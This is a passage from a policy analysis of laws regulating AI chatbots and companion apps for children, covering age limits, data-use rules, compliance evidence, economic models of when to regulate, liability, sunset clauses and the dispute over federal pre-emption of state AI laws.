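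The UK's minimum age of 18 is narrower. It is meant for sexual and romantic companions, though the July document describes services "that primarily offer sexualised content". The rule might not cover a companion that plays a devoted boyfriend but avoids sex, and the government hasn't published the definitions yet. Other chatbots will have to withhold sexual role-play from under-18s. The European Parliament has gone further and called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, but its resolution isn't binding.

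These rules resemble American age checks for pornography more than Australia's under-16 rule. Friends are less likely to pull a teenager back to a companion app than to social media, but the teenager can also switch to another app more easily. In the study of American browsing, half of the hours people had spent on large pornography sites were on sites that never complied. Appfigures, which tracks app stores, counted 337 companion apps making money in mid-2025, and a regulator can't watch the makers of 337 apps as closely as it can watch Meta.

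### What counts as a companion

A narrow definition of "companion" could exempt the chatbots that children use most. Adam Raine used ChatGPT, which OpenAI sells as a general assistant. As introduced in 2025, the GUARD Act defined a companion as a chatbot designed to encourage friendship or emotional interaction, but it required age checks for other chatbots too. Before the committee vote, senators limited the checks to companions. This change means adults wouldn't have to prove their age to get help with a spreadsheet, but it also gives companies a reason to argue that their chatbots aren't designed as companions.

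California's definition covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship across conversations. Eichen and Leong expect this to include some general chatbots. According to Tobey and colleagues, Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use a broader definition that covers any bot that simulates human conversation, with exceptions such as customer service bots.

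Exceptions can exclude major products from a law even when its definitions are broad. McQue (2026), in *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country*, reported that technology companies were trying to get some of their main products exempted from the rules. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* describes a group of similar state bills, all of which except Georgia's had an exception for web applications that could exempt Meta and Google. In the most restrictive of those bills, only the state attorney general could sue.

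### Training AI on children's conversations

Parental consent, the oldest of the four kinds of rule, still governs what companies do with children's data. When the FTC amended the COPPA Rule in 2025, it said that giving a child's personal information to another company to train AI is not integral to a service. An operator therefore needs a parent's separate consent to share the information for that purpose, and can't refuse to serve the child if the parent says no.

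A company that trains its own model on a child's conversations needs only the ordinary parental consent, as long as its notice to parents describes the use, but it may not keep the data indefinitely. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million after the FTC and the Justice Department alleged that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for years, partly to improve its speech recognition.

The actual-knowledge test limits these rules. Most large chatbots officially exclude children under 13, but many younger children use them anyway. If a child gave a false age, the company can treat the child's conversations as a teenager's or an adult's.

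Adam's Law covers everyone under 18 and doesn't depend on consent. A company may use a child's personal information only as far as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, to protect safety or to comply with the law. On a natural reading, that rules out using what a 15-year-old tells a chatbot to train a later model. A company could argue that training is part of "maintaining" the service, and a court may have to decide.

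The UK considered raising the age at which children can consent to the use of their data, now 13, but decided against it for now, according to *Government confirms further online safety measures for young people* (Coogan Jobes, 2026). Given COPPA's record, this does not seem like much of a loss.

### Data for judging the rules

From July 2027, SB 243 will require companies to report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports, according to a California Assembly analysis. The main figure is how often a company referred users to a crisis service. That number could rise because more users were distressed, more people used the chatbot, or the company got better at detecting distress, so it will be nearly useless by itself.

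The independent audits in Adam's Law should be better evidence of compliance. Companies must complete the first by January 2029 and describe how they tested their safeguards. The public will get only a high-level summary, but the attorney general can obtain the full report for cause. Companies with annual revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. That probably includes the makers of most specialised companion apps, so the early audits will mainly cover general assistants, which did much better in the 2025 test of teenage health emergencies.

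Neither law requires companies to measure whether children are better off or to give researchers access to conversations. The UK plans surveys about chatbots and will track health and police statistics. The Wellcome Trust is funding studies there with tens of thousands of teenagers, but they are about the social media ban.

In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies (Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI) to explain how their companion chatbots work. It asked how they test for harm to children, enforce age limits, make money from engagement and use conversations. The inquiry doesn't require the companies to change their products, but it can obtain information that an outside auditor can't. If the FTC publishes the answers, they could serve as a baseline from before most of the laws took effect.

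Because the states' laws start on different dates, researchers could also compare teenagers in New York with those in a state without a law, as others did with pornography laws. The comparison would work only if companies changed their products state by state, and researchers would need to run a survey before January.

### First signs of compliance

SB 243 has been in force for 11 months, and there seem to be no published measurements of compliance. Most of the other state laws haven't taken effect. The longest record comes from Italy, whose data protection authority ordered Replika to stop using Italians' data in February 2023, partly because the app had no real age check. When the authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, it found that the age check the company had since added was still deficient. One company in one country isn't much evidence, but the case fits the pattern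 under the older rules, where companies add age checks that children can easily pass.

States and families have already sued chatbot companies under older laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under ordinary consumer protection law, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Families have sued over defective design, failure to warn and negligence, as Public Knowledge's *Kids & Teens Safety Regulations for AI Chatbots Could Backfire* explains. It will be hard to tell whether any improvement in 2027 came from the new laws or from these lawsuits.

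In spring 2026 all the state chatbot laws were still enforceable, according to JD Supra. Legal challenges are likely once the stricter laws take effect. Adam's Law bans "dark patterns" and defines the term much as California's earlier design code did. The Ninth Circuit found the term too vague in that code, but the new ban may survive because it covers only the controls that Adam's Law itself requires.

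Congress has not yet passed any new rules for chatbots. In June the House approved a package of children's online safety bills (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026). An earlier version would have required chatbots to prompt users to take a break after three hours of uninterrupted use (IAPP, *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*). A Senate committee then advanced four rival proposals, and several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse.

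Nobody has measured how many children switch to unregulated chatbots because of the rules. Anyone with a good computer can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the files needed to run it, and talk to it with no age check, time limit or crisis referral. Few 12-year-olds are likely to do this. They are more likely to use a small foreign app that ignores American law, which takes a minute to install.

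### The case against

*How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose 2026) argues that many of these bills copy measures that didn't work for social media, such as age verification, content restrictions and blanket bans. Ambrose works at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that technology companies help fund. The Australian surveys lend some support to the criticism of bans. But Ambrose's alternatives include improving parental controls, which have about the worst record of any measure governments or companies have tried.

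The CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, asked New York to protect only children under 13, in line with COPPA (CCIA 2026). It correctly pointed out that a 16-year-old doing research needs a wider range of material than a seven-year-old. That is a good reason to have different rules for different ages, but a limit of 13 would have excluded Sewell Setzer, who was 14, and Adam Raine, who was 16.

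#### Privacy

A company has to check the ages of adults too in order to find the children. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. Suppose also that its software mistakes 12% of minors for adults, as OpenAI's reportedly did, and 5% of adults for minors, which is a guess. The software would restrict 88 minors and 45 adults, and those adults would have to send a selfie or an identity document to regain full access. A stricter setting would restrict more minors but also more adults.

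Those documents can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from an outside contractor. Some users had sent the photos to appeal a decision about their age. New York's deletion rule reduces this risk if companies and their contractors obey it.

#### Free speech

In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography websites, so age checks for sexual chatbots would probably survive a court challenge. The outcome is less clear for a chatbot that helps with essays and discusses politics, because adults would have to prove their age to reach speech that is lawful for everyone. Courts also haven't settled whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

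Vague wording makes the problem worse. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that New York's law left it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) made a similar complaint about Washington's bill. For example, a chatbot that tells a teenager their poem is wonderful could be giving encouragement or illegal flattery.

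#### Useful help

The Business Council of New York State warned in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that poorer pupils who use AI in place of a private tutor would lose the most if companies withdrew their products. New York's law doesn't ban tutoring, but a company may decide that young users aren't worth the legal risk. Adam's Law makes that decision easier because a company that identifies and excludes minors avoids nearly all of the law's duties, including the audits and default settings. Facebook made the same choice under COPPA when it barred children under 13 instead of asking their parents for consent.

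Emotional support is the hardest case. Adam's Law requires companies to prevent chatbots from encouraging a child to rely on them for it, although chatbots may still give information about abuse, neglect and bullying. When a company finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must either alert a linked parent, unless that would put the child in serious danger, or connect the child directly to a crisis line. These exceptions are sensible, but most of the young people in RAND's survey who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice hadn't discussed it with anyone. The rule will have helped them if a more cautious chatbot gets some of them to talk to an adult, but if they just stop asking, they will have lost the only place where they talked about it. None of the reports that California requires would show which had happened.

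## Arguments about when to regulate

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, a government can change it fairly easily but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, Genus and Stirling quote this passage and argue that scholars cite it far more often than they engage with the rest of his work.

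Early harms are hard to see partly because a new product keeps changing. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a product's effects become clear only once people use it widely and build it into their social and economic lives. By then companies depend on it for revenue and users for their friendships.

To manage this problem, Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, keep several options open, and avoid relying on a few very large systems. He also thought that past decisions about similar technologies could help a government avoid big mistakes with a new one. That applies to chatbots, because legislators already know from social media that children type false birth dates and that few parents use parental controls.

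### When it pays to wait

Suppose there is a 30% chance that a chatbot feature harms children. If it does, it causes 80 units of damage in each of two periods of, say, three years. A rule would prevent all of the damage, but it would also cost 20 units a period in useful help that children lose, whether or not the feature is harmful. The rule's expected benefit in one period is

$$0.3 \times 80 - 20 = 4.$$

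A regulator who acts now and never changes the rule therefore gains 8 over both periods, compared with having no rule. A regulator who waits gains nothing in the first period. If research then settles the question, the regulator adopts the rule only if the feature is harmful, and expects to gain $0.3 \times (80 - 20) = 18$. Waiting is then better by 10, even though it leaves children unprotected for three years.

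This result is fragile, as the table shows. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

| Assumption | Act now, keep the rule | Wait, then decide |
|---|---|---|
| Research settles the question | 8 | **18** |
| A late rule prevents only half of the damage, because habits have formed | **8** | 6 |
| Waiting produces no evidence | **8** | 4 |
| The rule costs 30 a period instead of 20 | −12 | **15** |

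Waiting therefore makes sense when the rule is expensive and evidence is coming, but it makes little sense when the harm is hard to reverse or nobody is doing the research. If the chance that research settles the question is $q$, waiting is worth $4 + 14q$, which exceeds 8 only if $q$ is above 29%. Research on social media might not have met that threshold. Instagram launched in 2010, and in 2026 a study for the UK's technology department still found that high-quality causal evidence was lacking.

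The calculation also assumes that legislators act once they have the evidence. If the chance that they will is less than 44%, acting now is better even when the research succeeds.

In this example, acting now and correcting the rule later gives the best result. The regulator gains 4 in the first period and, if research arrives while the rule is in force, 18 in the second, for a total of 22. But if lawmakers have a chance $f$ of leaving a mistaken rule in place, the total falls to $22 - 14f$. Once $f$ is above 29%, waiting is better again. So the right time to regulate depends on both the science and how reliably a government repeals its mistakes.

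Putting everything in the same units hides the hardest judgement, which is how many useful conversations would justify one child's death. The example also assumes that a rule doesn't stop the research, but if a law bans a feature completely, nobody will learn what it does to children.

### Models of AI adoption

Economists have worked out more elaborate versions of this problem for AI in general. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If a disaster happens, some industries can't switch back. Society learns simply by watching, so each year without a disaster is good news. If $\mu$ is the probability that a disaster is coming and $\lambda$ is the rate at which it would arrive, then

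$$\frac{d\mu}{dt} = -\lambda\mu(1-\mu).$$

In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the estimated probability that the technology is dangerous starts at 20%. If it is dangerous, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of industries would then be unable to stop using the technology. Four years without a disaster lower the estimated probability only to 17%, and full adoption should take about 40 years. If the technology improves faster, adoption should take almost 60 years, because a more capable technology would do more damage. Companies adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the damage, and a regulator can help by keeping the technology out of the riskiest industries until the danger looks small enough. As an example of irreversibility, Acemoglu and Lensman mention that it may be impossible to get chatbots out of secondary education even after it becomes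 clear that they harm learning.

When applied to children's products, the argument's weak point is its assumption that everyone would notice a disaster. Social media's suspected effect on teenagers was gradual, and researchers still argue about it. If people would notice only one disaster in five, four quiet years should lower the estimate only from 20% to just over 19%. If few researchers have looked for an epidemic of loneliness caused by chatbots, four years without proof of one is weak evidence that chatbots are safe.

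Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion by assuming that society learns about harm by using the technology. Let $b$ be the benefit of full adoption in one period, $d$ the larger damage if the technology is harmful, $\mu$ the chance that it is, and $\delta$ the weight on the second period. If people can abandon the technology after discovering the harm, full adoption now is worthwhile when

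$$b - \mu d + \delta(1-\mu)b > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad \mu < \frac{(1+\delta)b}{d+\delta b}.$$

(The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the last denominator, but its payoffs imply a plus sign.) Suppose the damage is four times the benefit and $\delta$ is 0.9. Without learning, society should adopt the technology only if the chance of harm is below 25%. With learning, the limit rises to 39%, because a bad first period reveals the problem. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should slow down, while a pessimistic one may still want to allow some use in order to learn.

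Gans has a good reason for preferring real use to laboratory tests. A new social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test and still change how people behave once everybody has it. But Gans's model also assumes that wider use always makes harm easier to detect, and that full adoption reveals it with certainty. Nearly every teenager used social media, yet the dispute over its harms continued, partly because few comparable teenagers didn't use it. A comparison of users with non-users is most precise when half of children use the product. If 95% use it, researchers need about five times as many children for the same precision. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), which is less technical, avoids this problem by calling for small-scale experiments instead of a pause.

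The third model makes such experiments compulsory. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that developers are more optimistic than regulators about the risks and that regulators can't observe what developers believe. Suppose a product earns $50 million and a regulator expects it to do $100 million of damage. A developer who expects only $20 million of damage will release it, even if the law makes the company pay for all the harm. The best policy in the model is to require a test on a limited number of users and then approve the product or withdraw it. An earlier version of the paper (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023) recommended combining tests with liability, so the best policy depends on what the model assumes about beliefs.

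Guerreiro and colleagues also consider users who ignore harm to themselves. Many 13-year-olds fit that description. People normally pay less for a product that hurts them, which restrains the company. If they don't notice the harm, the company loses that restraint, and the case for testing and approval gets stronger.

A test can still miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot contributes to one death a year among every 100,000 children who use it. A year-long test with 10,000 children would have about a 10% chance of including such a death, and nobody could be sure of its cause. Children would also need their parents' consent to take part, and those whose parents agree may not be the ones at greatest risk.

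This suggests treating different harms differently. Testers can check before release whether a chatbot responds properly to a suicidal message, but they can't find out in a laboratory whether a year with an AI companion makes children lonelier. A staged release to randomly chosen teenagers, with their families' agreement, would provide more evidence about that long-term effect than either a ban or a release to everyone.

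### Timing, enforcement and the object of the rule

If Collingridge was right, early rules should work better than late ones, as long as lawmakers guess correctly what to regulate. The older rules for children don't fit that pattern very well.

| Rule | Timing | Object | Pressure to comply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPPA in children's apps, up to 2018 | Early | Data | About two FTC cases a year | 57% of apps had a potential violation |
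| Google's store policies, up to 2023 | Late | Data | Removal from the store | Apps sending the advertising ID fell from 59% to 8.8% |
| EU-backed voluntary principles, 2009 | Fairly early | Design | None | 2 of 14 sites limited minors' profiles to approved contacts by default |
| Children's Code, 2021 | Late | Design | Fines of up to 4% of turnover | Four companies announced 25 default protections that year |
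| Australia's under-16 rule, up to April 2026 | Late | Age | Large fines, none imposed | Children with accounts fell from 52% to 42% |

Differences in enforcement best explain these results. COPPA and Google's policies both covered data from children's Android apps, but developers feared Google more than the FTC. The 2009 principles and the Children's Code both called for private profiles, but companies made far more changes under the Code, which had legal force. The later rule in each pair worked better, but that doesn't mean delay helped, since governments and companies may only be willing to enforce rules strictly after the public is angry about the harm.

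Enforcement gets companies to comply with a rule, but compliance helps only with what the rule covers. Perfect compliance with COPPA would have done little for a 14-year-old on Instagram, because the law covered neither 14-year-olds nor the feed.

Timing still mattered for the children who grew up before the Code's defaults arrived. But the products were easier to change than the dilemma implies, since companies changed their defaults within months once they had a reason to. The feeds, which bring in the money, and children's habits were harder to change.

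COPPA was much harder to change than most of the products it covered. Its age limit of 13 and its actual-knowledge test have lasted 28 years. Congress left the FTC room to update the definition of personal information, which it did, but wrote the age limit and the knowledge test into the statute. *Protecting Children Online*, from the Mercatus Center, a think tank that favours free markets, argues that only Congress should change which ages the law covers. That view is defensible on democratic grounds, but it means that a mistake in the statute can remain in force while several generations of children grow up.

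These few laws can't support a firm answer. They differ in timing (early or late), enforcement (strict or lax) and target (data or design), which makes eight combinations, and the table has no early design rule with strict enforcement. The laws also come from different countries, and their results measure different things. The evidence for enforcement is moderately good because it comes from two fairly close comparisons, but the evidence about timing is poor.

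### Act now or wait for proof

People who argue for regulating AI now usually start with the example of social media, as the Ada Lovelace Institute does in criticizing reactive regulation. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues more generally that regulators of complex systems may not have complete information until intervention has become more expensive or less effective, so they should sometimes act on interim results.

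5Rights' *UK’s Protection of Children Code* cites a survey by Internet Matters from a year after the UK's children's safety duties began. In the survey, 68% of children had noticed more safety measures, but 52% had experienced at least one of the harms the law was meant to address, and around a third of 9- to 12-year-olds used TikTok. 5Rights takes this as a reason for stricter enforcement. The survey supports that conclusion better than it supports the claim that the rules made children safer, because children can notice a safety measure without being protected by it.

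People who favor waiting want proof of harm before lawmakers add restrictions. The Mercatus Center says rules should "prevent or discourage real harm in a cost-effective way" and regards COPPA's first 20 years as relatively successful. The 2018 audit, in the law's 20th year, makes that judgment hard to accept for children's apps. The Center's warning that rules for teenagers are more expensive than rules for young children is more convincing. Teenagers and adults use the same services, so a company would have to check everyone's age.

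Howell (2026), in *Is Australian Social Media Age-Gating Working?*, called Australia's ban "neither effective nor proportionate". Howell pointed out that eSafety, the regulator, had dealt with only about 840 cyberbullying complaints in a year and saw no notable change in complaints during the ban's first two months. Complaint counts are a poor measure of how common bullying is, because a child normally has to recognise the problem and someone has to report it to a government office. Two months is also very early to judge the ban. Still, a government that bans something should be able to say which number it expects to fall.

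The evidence of harm is stronger for some risks than for others. The FBI warned in the 1990s that predators could use children's contact details, and chat logs now record how some chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers. Even a cautious legislator has enough evidence to act on those risks. There is much less evidence that chatbot companionship itself harms a typical teenager, so a strict limit on ordinary conversation is more likely to be a mistake.

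Waiting for proof also requires someone to produce it. Companies hold the logs but have little reason to publish a study that might lead to regulation. Supporters of waiting should therefore want laws that require companies to provide access to their data, since waiting without evidence was worth only 4 in the example above.

### Leaving it to the courts

Courts can punish harm without anyone having to predict it. In a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Gans found that in many scenarios, liability and other remedies applied after harm occurs work better than restrictions imposed beforehand. A legislator might ban the wrong feature, while a company that has to pay for injuries can look for the cheapest way to prevent them.

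Lawsuits also uncover evidence, such as Meta's unpublished test in which people went a week without Facebook. And they can work quickly, as they seem to have done with Character.AI.

But the first jury verdict in the current wave of social media lawsuits came more than 15 years after Instagram launched. Section 230 was one obstacle, though it may give chatbot companies less protection, since their own models write the replies. A settlement can also end a case before anyone establishes what happened, as it did in Garcia's case. Families can sue only after an injury, and a jury will struggle to attribute gradual loneliness to one app.

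Liability works worst against small companies. Meta can easily pay the $6 million in total damages set by the Los Angeles jury, but a companion app with revenue of $500,000 can't, so the threat of a larger award gives it no more reason to be careful. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this limit on what a company can pay weakens liability even when the company and the regulator agree about the risk. With hundreds of companion apps on sale, lawsuits are a poor substitute for basic safety rules, though they are useful as a backstop.

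### Rules with review dates

A fourth group would act early but make the rules easy to change. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) describes flexible regulation and early forecasting as ways out of Collingridge's dilemma. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the capacity to regulate now, because acting too early can lock in bad rules and acting too late may leave no chance to act. Their argument is about AI that transforms society, but it applies just as well to an agency that has to check companion apps. The FTC had so few staff working on COPPA that it could hardly have corrected its approach quickly.

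A review date alone doesn't achieve much. The FTC's 2006 review left the COPPA Rule unchanged, and the latest revision of the rule took almost six years. Australia has a better plan, because it included surveys and an independent review from the start. Adam's Law in California requires only audits, so a review of it may show little beyond whether companies complied.

A sunset clause, which ends a law unless legislators renew it, puts the burden of acting on those who want to keep the law. In the worked example, failing to renew a good rule would lose $0.3 \times 60 = 18$ on average, while failing to repeal a bad one would lose $0.7 \times 20 = 14$. If legislators are equally likely to neglect either task, an ordinary review is slightly better. If the chance of harm is below 25%, a sunset is better. A sunset therefore suits restrictions based on weak suspicion, such as a daily limit on harmless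 conversation, but would be a poor choice for a rule against sexual role-play with children.

Powers to update a rule work best if Congress or Parliament sets the purpose and leaves the details to a regulator. The UK plans to do this with the length of its compulsory chatbot breaks. But this flexibility also lets a regulator weaken a rule, and companies need time to redesign their products when a rule changes. Requiring companies to provide access to data matters more than either mechanism. Without that access, the people who review a rule in three years will know little more than the people who wrote it.

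### The fight over state laws

In the United States, the argument about when to regulate AI has become an argument about who may regulate it. In December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI. It called for a federal law to override many state AI laws, but exempted child safety protections. Six months later, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI anyway.

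Congress has considered several versions of the idea. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, drafted a bill that would pre-empt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the bill did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI". According to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), the bill would block state laws related to AI development.

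The White House then offered to support federal age verification, the Kids Online Safety Act, and a bill against AI copies of people's voices and faces if Congress blocked state AI laws, according to *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026). Free speech groups objected. The Kids Online Safety Act would give platforms a duty to reduce harms to minors such as addiction-like use and sexual exploitation, so the offer would have traded state rules on AI for federal rules on online services generally.

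By September, three senators were negotiating another bill. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that it would override state AI laws, let the government block unsafe models, and require developers of the most advanced models to design them to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators had not published the text. One of them, Ted Cruz, had cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that they had no consensus and that Trump remained opposed.

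The effect of an exception for child safety depends heavily on its wording. California's default time limits for minors clearly concern child safety, but its restrictions on using children's data could affect how a company trains a model, which the company might call AI development. New York's ban on flattering children could force changes to a model that adults also use. If the exception is narrow, companies could challenge the parts of these laws that most affect the product itself.

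Supporters of a national law have a reasonable point about coverage, since California and New York have about a sixth of the country's people. A federal rule could be much weaker than those states' rules and still protect more children, unless companies apply the California defaults everywhere. Complying with different state laws also costs a small company more, relative to its size, than it costs Google.

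This argument omits a drawback of pre-emption, which is that researchers can compare states only while their laws differ. If Congress blocked state laws for three years without passing rules of its own, the country would be waiting for evidence while stopping some of the experiments that could produce it. A single national rule would protect children in every state, but researchers could no longer compare states, and a mistake in the statute could last as long as COPPA's age limit has.
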